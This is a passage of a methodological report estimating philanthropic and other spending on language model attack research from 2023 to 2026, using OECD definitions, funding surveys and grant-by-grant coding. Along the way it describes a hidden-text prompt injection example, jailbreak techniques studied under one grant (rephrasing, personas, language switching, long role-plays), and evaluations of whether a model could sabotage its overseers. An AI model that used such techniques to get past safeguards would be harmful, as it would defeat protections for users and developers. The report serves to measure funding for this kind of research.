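# Estimating total spending on language model attack research, 2023 to 2026

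## What counts as spending on language model attack research?

Language model attack research is the study of how people can make a language model break its developer's rules, and how well the protections around the model hold when someone tries. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. University groups, government institutes, AI companies, specialist security firms and hobbyists do this research. Foundations, taxpayers, the AI companies and venture investors pay for most of it, and no official body adds up what they pay. Estimating the total for 2023 to 2026 first requires deciding which work counts as attack research and which sums count as spending on it.

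### The work

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or built it to refuse. For example, if a museum builds its website chatbot to refuse to give away the answers to a children's quiz, anything a visitor types that gets the chatbot to reveal them is a jailbreak.

*Prompt injection* usually comes from someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a café owner might hide text on a page of bus times so that a chatbot asked to summarise the page ends its summary with an advertisement for the café.

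*Red teaming* means testing a system by attacking it with approval from its owner or a public body. For example, the museum might pay two students to spend a week trying to extract the quiz answers and write down what worked. *Safeguards* are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that developers use to stop misuse. One safeguard would be a filter that compares every reply with the answer sheet before the visitor sees it.

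Professionals follow the same pattern but put in more effort. The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team sometimes uses an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts. It gives its findings to the developer, whose staff try to fix the problem and report back.

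Attacks also seem to cost more to find than they used to. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, a company that stages public attack contests. The latest has $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic and other sponsors. In the first contest, in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Contestants now attack agents, which are models that browse the web and take actions, and somebody must first build a realistic simulated environment where they can do so safely. Fredrikson sells this kind of testing and has an interest in calling it difficult, but building these environments does take extra engineering, which belongs in the cost of a study.

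### Three boundaries

The narrow boundary includes studies that find attacks or measure how well they work. It matches the definition of *attack research* used for all the estimates below, which is work whose main product is new knowledge of how language models can be attacked or how well safeguards resist attack. An outsider can often check whether work falls inside this boundary, because the work tends to end in a paper or a written method. But the people who find an attack often build the defence in the same project, so a single grant or salary pays for both. Dividing that money requires an *attack share*, the fraction of a wider budget or grant that goes to attack research, and that fraction is usually a judgement.

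The middle boundary adds defences developed against the attacks. There is good reason to include them, because nobody can show that a defence works without attacking it, and the British institute's attacks and the developers' fixes are parts of one process. But it is hard to tell where defence stops. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. It also reports that better training methods in 2025 made models harder to attack, and that prompt injections succeeded less often over time. Much of the spending on that improvement is probably part of the general cost of training models, and outsiders cannot separate it.

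The wide boundary adds routine product testing and commercial AI security. A bank that buys a filter for its customer chatbot is paying to deal with the same attacks, so readers who want to know what the problem costs the economy will want that money included. Commercial testers also find attacks that no academic has described. Still, much of this spending goes to repeating known checks on different products. A wide total will rise when more companies deploy chatbots, even if no one learns anything new about attacking them.

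The central figures in the estimates below use the narrow boundary, with the middle and wide figures beside them. Five sample items fall like this:

| Item | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University jailbreak benchmark (a set of test requests for comparing models) | Narrow | Its main product is a new way of measuring attacks |
| AI company's pre-release test | Wide, except for any search for new attacks, which is narrow | Most of it repeats known checks on a new model |
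| Misuse classifier (a program that flags harmful requests) | Middle | It is a defence |
| Bug bounty payment (a reward to an outsider who reports a flaw) | Narrow for a new jailbreak or prompt injection; outside all three for an ordinary software fault | The developer is buying a finding |
| Firewall product (a filter that companies buy for their chatbots) | Wide | The customer is buying protection |

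### Where research ends and routine testing begins

The pre-release test is the awkward item in that table, and statisticians have dealt with similar cases for decades. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, first published its guide to counting research spending in 1963. National statisticians around the world use it, and the 2015 edition is the OECD's current one. In the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), research and development (R&D) means "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of what people already know. An activity has to pass five tests:

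- it aims at new findings (novel);
- it rests on ideas that are not obvious (creative);
- nobody can be sure of the result, or of the time and money it will take (uncertain);
- someone has planned it, budgeted for it and kept records (systematic);
- others could use or reproduce the results (transferable or reproducible).

The last test does not require publication. Unpublished attack studies inside AI companies can still qualify if the companies record the results for their own researchers.

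The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, even when research staff carry them out. For example, it counts a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug, but not blood tests at an ordinary check-up. In software, it counts the creation of original security techniques but not standard methods of security verification. Running last year's list of known jailbreaks against this year's model looks a lot like the ordinary check-up.

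But one could answer that a new model is comparable to a new drug. The draft of the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), which supplements the 2015 manual, gives this some support; the OECD released the finished guidance in June 2025. The draft likens evaluating a machine learning model before release to a phase 3 clinical trial, the last stage of testing before a drug is approved, which counts as R&D by convention. But evaluation counts only so far as the research part of the project needs it, and the kind of uncertainty it resolves also matters. Britain's tax authority, whose advice to companies the OECD summarises in the same document, is stricter about security testing. It requires a test to inform the assessment of a clear hypothesis, and gives no research tax relief for a test that purely confirms performance.

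The rule in the table therefore places spending on a fixed set of known attacks, run before every release, in the wide boundary. Spending on an open-ended search for unknown attacks goes in the narrow one, regardless of whose staff do it or what the company calls it. Where a developer's records mix the two, the spending can be separated only by applying an attack share.

This line will shift between 2023 and 2026. The OECD warns that automation may make parts of machine learning work routine, which would call into question whether they count as R&D. An automated attack that was a discovery in 2023 may be a standard check by 2026, and the cost of running it would then move from the narrow boundary to the wide one. The five tests also don't separate the narrow boundary from the middle one, since a new defence passes them as easily as a new attack, so that division depends only on the purpose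 of the work.

### Kinds of money

Announcements about AI safety and security quote different kinds of sum in the same units. A *commitment* is money that a funder has promised or awarded, often for several years, whether or not anyone has spent it. *Expenditure* is money spent in a given year on staff, computing and other costs. A *transfer* is money that one organisation passes to another, and it is counted twice in a total if both report it. Only expenditure shows how much work was done in a year. The OECD measures expenditure, so its statistics count a grant in the years when the recipient spends it on research, even if the money arrived earlier.

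Business figures need even more care because neither investment nor revenue directly measures research spending. An *equity investment* buys part of a company, which may spend the money on attack research, sales staff, or rent, or leave it unspent for a while. The OECD treats venture capital as the company's own funds, so it counts in research statistics only when the company spends it on research. *Revenue*, the money customers pay, usually exceeds the cost of the work because the price includes profit and wear on equipment. When the customer is an AI developer, that money is already counted in the developer's expenditure.

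The *acquisition price* of a company, such as a small red teaming firm bought by a large security company, goes to the previous owners for past work and hoped-for profits, and does not fund new research. Under a similar OECD rule, buying patents and licences that come out of earlier research does not count as funding R&D.

Even an accurate spending total would understate the effort that goes into attack research, because some of that effort involves no money. The OECD leaves out research that individuals do in their own time, which is a larger gap here than in most fields. About 15,000 people joined the online community around Gray Swan's original contests, and Kahn reports that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. A spending total would include a prize paid to that lawyer but not the lawyer's unpaid time. The OECD also excludes donated equipment, and by the same reasoning a total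 would exclude free model access that a developer might give to outside researchers.

### Counting by funder and counting by performer

There are two ways to add up research spending. A *funder-based count* adds up what funders report having paid or promised to others. A *performer-based count* adds up what organisations spend on doing the research, whoever funds it.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In December 2024 a foundation promises a university $3 million for attack research, in three equal payments from 2025 to 2027. In 2025 the university receives $1 million. It spends $600,000 on its own researchers, passes $300,000 to a small laboratory that spends all of it, and keeps $100,000 for 2026.

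- Counting the foundation's commitments gives $3 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. A third of the sum is for 2027, outside the period altogether.
- Counting the foundation's payments gives $1 million in 2025.
- Counting what the performers spent gives $600,000 + $300,000 = $900,000 in 2025.
- Adding up all the money that left each of the three organisations in 2025 gives $1 million + $900,000 + $300,000 = $2.2 million, more than twice the cost of the work.

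The OECD strongly recommends the performer-based count. The performer knows how much of the money went on research, where it came from and in which year the work took place. A funder often cannot know how much of a grant the recipient handed on. The OECD sees funder reports mainly as evidence of what funders intend. It also excludes the cost of raising and distributing grants from the research total, so the cost of running a foundation's own office does not count.

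Under the same rules, a performer's costs are pay, materials and services such as rented computing, a proportionate share of overheads, and the full price of equipment in the year of purchase. They exclude depreciation. When a machine serves several purposes, the owner should divide its price between them, for instance by the number of research staff among its users. This matters a good deal inside an AI company, where attack researchers may use the same chips as other teams without being billed for them.

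The better method often can't be used for attack research because few performers publish accounts detailed enough to show spending on one line of research. Funders tend to publish lists of grants, so most estimates will have to start from funders' data and correct for timing and for money that recipients pass on to others.

### Why no official total exists

National statistical offices survey research spending, but their categories are too coarse to isolate research on language model attacks. The OECD manual for these surveys sorts all research into 42 fields. The closest field, "computer and information sciences", has no subdivision for AI or for language model security.

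Company accounts don't show this spending either. According to the OECD's software guidance, US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs for each period, but not a breakdown by subject. Amazon does not identify even that total in its filings to the US financial regulator, arguing that any line between research and its other technology work would be imprecise. Many countries legally require companies to answer official research surveys, but confidentiality rules keep individual answers from the public. These surveys can also miss young companies, because business registers can be slow to add fast-growing software start-ups.

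The work is also scattered inside the organisations that do it. According to the OECD, surveys commonly miss research done outside research departments, during pilot testing or general technology development. Attack research fits that description because machine learning researchers, security engineers and product teams all do some of it under their own budgets. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites papers from machine learning and security conferences, a security researcher's blog, a company's leaderboard of model robustness, and the sales page for a product called AI Firewall. No single department would have paid for all of those, and in most companies no one has had a reason to add up what different departments spend on such work.

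## What do surveys of AI safety funding measure?

No official total exists, so the nearest substitutes are unofficial surveys of *AI safety* funding. AI safety is work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes attack research, but also studies of how models work inside, policy advice and courses for new researchers. The surveys are funder-based counts because they mostly add up what funders have promised or handed out.

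There are two main surveys of AI safety funding. Stephen McAleese's overview has figures up to 2024 and is now useful mainly as history and for its method. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list for 2025 and 2026.

### McAleese's total for 2023

For *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025), McAleese went through the grant databases of the largest funders. Three of them account for most of the philanthropic money in 2023:

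- Open Philanthropy, which gives away money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave about $46 million. It has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million. This one is partly an estimate: the fund granted $6.67 million in all, and McAleese judged that about two thirds went to AI safety.

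These add up to about $80 million. McAleese's estimates for everyone else come to roughly another $65 million: $32 million for the safety teams of four companies, $11 million for universities, $10 million each for two new industry grant funds, and $1 million or more each for two groups of smaller donors. Adding the two gives about $145 million. This total probably counts some money twice, because Open Philanthropy paid for part of a government programme that makes up most of the university figure.

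McAleese excluded one transfer, Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, from the chart of yearly giving. But the chart still counts multi-year grants in the year of the award, so its yearly totals vary more than the amount of work did. For example, a five-year grant of $11 million to a university centre appears entirely in 2021.

McAleese also used a narrow definition of AI safety, aiming to measure research on the dangers of very advanced AI, including human extinction, and leaving out nearer-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. A study of how to trick a shopping chatbot into revealing customers' addresses is attack research, but it could easily fall outside the survey.

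### Pricing a company's safety team

McAleese estimated the $32 million for companies differently, because their internal spending doesn't appear in published lists of grants. McAleese multiplied the number of people on each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling was based on the tax returns of two nonprofit research groups. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

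Anthropic shows how this works. LinkedIn gave it 164 employees at the time, and McAleese guessed that 10 to 40 of them worked on safety, at a median salary of $360,000. Doubling the salary gives $720,000 a head, but McAleese's table has $600,000 for Anthropic without an explanation. At $600,000, the arithmetic is:

- 10 people × $600,000 = $6 million a year
- 25 people (the midpoint) × $600,000 = $15 million a year
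- 40 people × $600,000 = $24 million a year

McAleese's published range for Anthropic is a little wider, $6.2 million to $32 million, because it comes from Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that runs a calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges. McAleese also estimated spending for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a small London start-up. Using the midpoint team size for all four companies gives a total of $30.5 million, close to McAleese's total of $32 million.

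The published range for the four companies together, $19 million to $54 million, is probably too narrow. Adding the four low figures gives $12 million, and adding the four high ones gives $73 million. The simulation produces a tighter range because a guess that is too high for one company will often offset one that is too low for another. That is reasonable for team sizes, which could be wrong in either direction, but an error in the overhead factor would affect all four companies at once. With Redwood's ratio of 3.3 and the same midpoint teams, the total is about $55 million, which is above the top of the range. McAleese thought the estimate was conservative because AI developers probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

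McAleese estimated what it would cost to pay for these teams if they worked at nonprofits. That is a replacement cost, and a company's actual spending could be much higher. The method is still worth keeping for attack research because salaries are fairly easy to find. Headcount is harder, since outsiders can look up how many people a company employs but can only guess how many of them spend their time attacking models.

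### Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders and was current as of 1 November 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last two rows are calculated.

| Funder | 2025 | Basis | 2026, expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | Its public grant lists | 1,000 | Forecast by an employee |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | 60 | Post by an employee | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
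| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | Published recommendations | 64 | Published recommendations, still subject to change |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | Forum page | 100 | Its stated maximum for all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | Estimate | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | 10 | Its announcement | 20 | Estimate |
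| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | No grants listed | 250 | Estimate from grants it was finalising in June |
| Astralis Foundation (pools donors' money) | not given | | 100 | Job advertisement |
| Lightcone Commons (recommends grants to donors) | 0 | Launched in 2026 | 45 | Its own expectation |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | Mostly their own records | 33 | Mostly extrapolation |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

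The 2025 total is much better documented than the 2026 total. About four fifths of the 2025 total comes from funders' own grant records or announcements. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million is the only large figure with a published list of recipients, and it makes up less than 4% of that year's total.

Forecasts for 2026 have also changed a lot within months. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast about $350 million for the year. Manifund reached that figure by doubling the rise in Longview's published running total, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. By November, Manifund had replaced this estimate with the $200 million target. The table lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, while a separate Manifund database lists $25 million.

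Coefficient's $1 billion figure matters most, but its staff have used it for different categories of spending. Manifund's source is Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's description of the same division gives about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity combined. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), not counting biosecurity, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Yet in March, its chief executive had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

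### Missing grants and unspent money

Even the reported figures keep changing. Manifund adds together two of Coefficient Giving's grant lists, and the total for one of them fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient moved grants to another date or category. The lists also omit some large grants. For 2026, the two lists together showed about $287 million by the autumn, while Coefficient reports committing $352 million to its AI safety work in August alone.

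Gaps like these can change a survey's conclusion. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first reported a steady decline since 2022 in giving by funders linked to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the philanthropy in AI safety. Readers then pointed to missing sources, and one suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 grants on global catastrophic risks. Jacco added the new data and dropped the finding of an overall decline.

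Double counting looks like a smaller problem. Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows but doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. The one overlap that is easy to check supports this. About $1.75 million of Manifund's own $6 million in 2025 came through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's account, but that is only 0.3% of the total.

Estimates of money given or promised can be much larger than estimates of spending. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an annual review from an investment firm, forecast that the 11 major American AI safety organisations would spend $133 million in 2025. Manifund's funders gave or promised more than four times as much that year. Part of the gap is money for universities, smaller groups and organisations outside the United States, and part is grants that recipients will spend over several years. Nobody has published a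 breakdown showing the size of each part.

One of Jacco's readers argued for adding up what each organisation receives, which is close to the performer-based count that the OECD recommends. The reader acknowledged that this would be very hard, and another who had looked into it found the data harder to get than expected.

A rough comparison suggests that the public lists also miss a good deal of money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, but the 2024 figures available for Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund add up to less than $250 million. This is weak evidence of a gap, because "about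 20 times" is a loose multiple and Coefficient may have counted policy work that those figures leave out.

### How much of the rise is growth?

Coefficient's giving was $46 million in 2023 according to one survey and $409 million in 2025 according to Manifund's, almost nine times as much. Some of the difference is growth, but Manifund also counts more kinds of work. Its figure includes everything on Coefficient's two lists, including policy, training and field-building.

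Coefficient Giving has published two series of its own that help to separate the effects. It put its technical AI safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, 3.4 times as much. (The 2024 figure happens to equal McAleese's for 2023.) For technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, it reported $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, 2.1 times as much.

Suppose that the work McAleese counted in 2023 was roughly what Coefficient calls technical safety, and that spending on it stayed at $46 million in 2024. The ninefold rise then splits into three steps:

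- Widening the scope in 2024, from $46 million to $168 million, multiplies the figure by 3.7.
- Growth from 2024 to 2025, from $168 million to $351 million, multiplies it by 2.1.
- Moving to Manifund's still wider scope, from $351 million to $409 million, multiplies it by 1.2.

By this method, growth multiplied the total by 2 and wider scope multiplied it by a little more than 4. Calculating growth first, using the technical series, gives 3.4 for growth and 2.6 for scope. Coefficient's giving for comparable work therefore probably grew to between 2 and 3.5 times its earlier level, and the rest of the apparent increase comes from the wider scope.

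The split is approximate. McAleese's figure includes some work that isn't technical research, such as a $6.9 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends. Manifund's figure is also too low for its scope, because the list for Coefficient's main AI fund shows $324 million for 2025 including policy, while Coefficient reports $351 million without policy.

### Why neither survey has a figure for attack research

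Neither McAleese nor Manifund sorted grants by research topic, and many grants would be difficult to sort. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments of more than $30 million from several funders to FAR.AI, a research organisation whose work includes studying attacks on models. The money pays for both research and field-building. A funder's list can show who received such a grant, but the recipient decides how much of it to spend on attack research.

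In late 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants for the year so far by type. It found $28 million in grants, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave. The other 32% covered interpretability (the study of how models work inside), robustness (how well models hold up against hostile or unusual inputs), value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other approaches.

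Attack research could fall under either evaluations or robustness. A benchmark of jailbreaks would count as an evaluation, while a study of new attacks would probably come under robustness, along with many studies of defences. The analyst spent a few hours on the survey, classified most grants by their titles, and acknowledged errors. The total was also incomplete, since Coefficient Giving later put its technical grants for the full year at $46 million.

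The newest attempt is Manifund's *Trace*, a database that compiles grants from about two dozen sources. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants when it launched in August 2026. Users can break the money down by cause area, which is closer to what an estimate of attack research needs. But AI assigned most of the labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Manifund also fills gaps with its own guesses, which it marks as estimates. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of the recorded money. Trace is useful for finding grants, but someone would have to read about each one to decide how much of it funded attack research.

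Better labels would still leave out work that neither survey covers. Manifund's table has no row for research that AI companies do with their own staff, and McAleese's company figure is a guess about whole safety teams. University research is also hard to count. McAleese modelled the universities' contribution from sources outside the main safety funds, with results from $220,000 to $64 million a year, and settled on about $1 million in an ordinary year, reasoning that safety funders already paid for most of the university groups. That may be fair for research on the dangers of very advanced AI, but it seems much too low for attack research, because a computer security group can study jailbreaks on ordinary public grants without any contact with AI safety funders.

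Manifund's table also omits some of the money closest to attack research, though Manifund mentions it further down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023, mainly to develop new methods of red teaming and evaluation. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research and lists red teaming methods among its interests. Nvidia has promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These sums may be small compared with Coefficient's budget, but a larger share of them could well go to attack research.

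### Applying one share to everything

One shortcut is to multiply the whole field's funding by a single attack share. The 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants is almost the only published basis for choosing that share. The low share assumes that no evaluation money went to attacks and that the six other categories, including robustness, equally split the remaining 32%, so robustness received about 5%. The high share counts the entire 32% as attack research, which surely overcounts the five categories other than robustness. All the results below are calculated, in millions of dollars.

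| Funding the share applies to | Amount | At 5% | At 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's three main funders, 2023 | 80 | 4 | 26 |
| Coefficient's technical safety grants, 2025 | 157 | 8 | 50 |
| All of Manifund's funders, 2025 | 566 | 28 | 181 |
| All of Manifund's funders, 2026 forecast | 1,852 | 93 | 593 |

Estimates of spending on attack research in 2025 alone can range from $8 million to $181 million. The choice of share changes the estimate by a factor of about six, and the choice of total explains most of the remaining difference. The larger total is hard to defend because the shares describe technical grants, while that total includes policy groups and training courses whose work rarely involves attacking models. The range of $8 million to $50 million for Coefficient's technical grants is more sensible, but it covers one funder and relies on a quick classification of grants from a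 different year.

The share is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that grants for everything except evaluations fell from $43.4 million in 2023 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Late reporting explains some of that fall. But most of the evaluation money in 2024 came from a single call for benchmark proposals, so one funder's decision changed the mix for the whole year.

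Large grants cause a similar error. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The shortcut would add between $8 million and $51 million of that grant to the estimate for attack research, however Resolution spends the money. Attack research would also appear to more than triple between 2025 and 2026 just because Manifund expects its funders' total to do so.

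An attack share is safer to apply to one grant or team whose work someone has examined. A wrong guess about a $2 million grant can change the total by at most $2 million, and others can check the guess against what the recipient published.

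## How much did philanthropic funders give?

Grant descriptions identify only about $1.1 million of philanthropic money for attack research between 2023 and 2026. Adding a share of general support grants and an allowance for grants whose details aren't public gives about $5 million for 2025 and $8 million for 2026 to date. All three figures are calculated, and the larger two depend on guesses about how a few organisations divide their money.

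### Five grants that mention attacks or robustness

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, so its records come first. Most of them still use its old name, Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures publishes many of the same grants in its own database. Five grants have descriptions that mention attacks or resistance to them:

- Purdue University received $170,000 for research on making language models more robust against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, according to Open Philanthropy.
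- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $45,000 for a project on latent adversarial training led by Stephen Casper, also according to Open Philanthropy.
- ETH Zürich received $130,000 in September 2024. The money was for a benchmark of whether language model agents can devise attacks that beat published defences, according to Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark*.
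- ETH Zürich received another $20,000 in June 2025 to generate prompt injections with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Good Ventures lists agents as the target.
- The University of Oxford received $371,000 for work from March 2026 to July 2027, according to University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*.

These add up to $736,000 (calculated), but $586,000 of that, the money for Purdue, Berkeley and Oxford, pays for defences. The Berkeley and Oxford projects both develop latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers find inputs that defeat a model and train it to resist them. In the latent version, they search for harmful patterns in the model's internal activity instead. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the research it wanted to fund, lists as one advantage that researchers never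 have to find a working jailbreak. Such a project could therefore succeed without anyone learning a new way to attack a model.

### A rule for coding grants

A grant for a specific project qualifies for a closer look if the description published by the funder or the recipient contains *jailbreak*, *prompt injection*, *adversarial*, *attack*, *red teaming*, *backdoor* or *Trojan*, or a phrase about getting past safeguards. (A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave.) The word *robust* doesn't qualify a grant by itself, because researchers also use it to mean "reliable".

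The attack share then depends on what the project attacks and what it will mainly produce:

| Project, as described | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on language models, or measurements of how well they work | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both attacks and defences | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Adversarial work on an unstated kind of system | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grants for work on defences count only under the middle boundary. For a grant to a whole research group or organisation, the amount to count needs a separate estimate based on the group's work.

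The person compiling the estimate decides how to classify doubtful grants, and no second reader has checked the choices below. It would be better for two people to classify every grant separately and publish how often they disagreed.

Three grants show how this works.

**Maryland, $1 million.** Furong Huang leads a one-year project on how models evade their own safety rules, according to the University of Maryland's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*. Her team rephrases requests, assigns the model a persona, switches languages and holds long role-plays to find out when a model that first refused will comply. The team also looks for replies in which the model refuses but still provides most of the answer. The grant qualifies because its description refers to bypassing safeguards, and the whole $1 million counts because the project studies how safeguards fail.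 The award was public by November 2025, and the estimate assigns half of it to 2025 and half to 2026.

The description of Lin Li and Yarin Gal's $371,000 grant at Oxford also qualifies, since it mentions adversarial prompts that bypass safeguards. But they plan to produce a better training method. Existing methods often train a model against internal states that no real prompt would cause, which can make it refuse harmless requests. Li and Gal want to search only states that a real input could reach. They will explore many possible attacks, but mainly as training material, so the attack share is zero and the grant counts only under the middle boundary. Spread evenly over 17 months, the grant comes to $196,000 by the end of November 2026 and $175,000 after that (calculated).

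Maksym Andriushchenko of ELLIS Institute Tübingen received $1 million from Coefficient Giving in January 2026 for AI safety research, according to the institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). The institute's description covers the safety of autonomous agents and rigorous evaluations but contains none of the qualifying words. However, Open Philanthropy cited earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues as an example of jailbreak research. A strict word search would miss the grant, while counting all of it would probably overstate spending on attack research. Because the money supports a research group, this report counts the same estimated share of it as of the general support grants below.

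The other project grants are small. A team at the University of Waterloo received $58,100 in September 2025 to study backdoors in language models, including both attacks and defences. ETH Zürich's US foundation received $25,000 for a Trojan detection competition in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, and such a contest also involves both. The ETH benchmark is harder to classify. A language model carries out the attacks, but the description doesn't specify whether the defences protect language models or other systems, such as image classifiers, so the grant counts only towards the high figure.

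The central total for these project grants is $1.06 million (calculated). A single Maryland award, which the university chose to announce, accounts for 94% of it.

### Searching the funder's database

A wider search also returns many grants that don't fund research on attacking language models. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2,937,000 for a benchmark of how well language model agents can carry out cyberattacks on computer systems. A $3,390,000 grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for a "cyberoffense benchmark" appears to fund the same kind of work. Including both would add $6.3 million, about six times the total for the correctly coded project grants. Berkeley also received $100,000 for an AI red teaming bootcamp, according to Open Philanthropy, but a bootcamp mainly trains people rather than producing research.

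Qualifying grants are rare. In a November 2025 copy of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, the first page listed 13 grants for AI risk, all from June 2025 and together worth $29.2 million (calculated). The only one with a title about attacks on language models was the $20,000 for ETH Zürich, less than 0.1% of the money. This is a tiny sample, and a grant with a vague title could still pay for attack research. The records also lag, since the newest grants in the copy were five months old.

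Coefficient's 2025 call for proposals should have produced many more. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas. Five of them formed a cluster called adversarial machine learning:

- jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment;
- control evaluations, which test whether a model could sabotage the people overseeing it;
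- backdoors and similar stress tests;
- alternatives to adversarial training;
- robust unlearning, which means permanently removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

The call was likely to fund less attack research than the cluster's name suggests. The last two areas are mainly about defences. In the jailbreaks area, the funder preferred research on inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident over research on inputs from a deliberate attacker. It was also less interested in rules that appear only in a prompt, the kind that prompt injection studies usually test.

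Two known grants from the call fit this preference. Both went to Huan Sun, according to Ohio State University's *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). One is for research on agents that go wrong "despite benign input", and the other is for research on the reasoning limits of the design behind most language models. Neither counts as attack research under the coding rule, although Sun has worked on attacks before.

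The call still gives a way to estimate awards that are missing from the records. Suppose that only the areas on jailbreaks and backdoors produced attack research, and that half of their money went to it:

- If all 21 areas received equal amounts, the two areas got $3.8 million and attack research got $1.9 million.
- If the money went only to the eight areas that the funder marked as favourites, again equally, the two areas got $10 million and attack research got $5 million.

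The midpoint is about $3.4 million (calculated). The Maryland, Waterloo and smaller ETH grants may have come from the same call, so we subtract their $1.05 million to avoid counting them twice. That leaves about $2.4 million in unidentified awards. We use the equal split for convenience, and a single large award could make it wrong.

### General support grants

A general support grant funds an organisation as a whole, so its description rarely helps in estimating how much went to attack research. FAR.AI is the most important case. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists four uses for the money it secured in 2025, but gives no budget for any of them: more technical researchers, a new governance team, fellowships, and events. FAR.AI's past research covers adversarial robustness, interpretability and red teaming. In 2026, its researchers bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro,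 a Chinese model, in nearly every attempt.

The attack share is the fraction of FAR.AI's money spent on technical research, multiplied by the fraction of that research which is about attacks. Both fractions below are judgements:

| | Money spent on research | Research on attacks | Attack share | Share of $30 million (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | one third | one third | 11% | $3.3 million |
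| Central | one half | one half | 25% | $7.5 million |
| High | three quarters | two thirds | 50% | $15 million |

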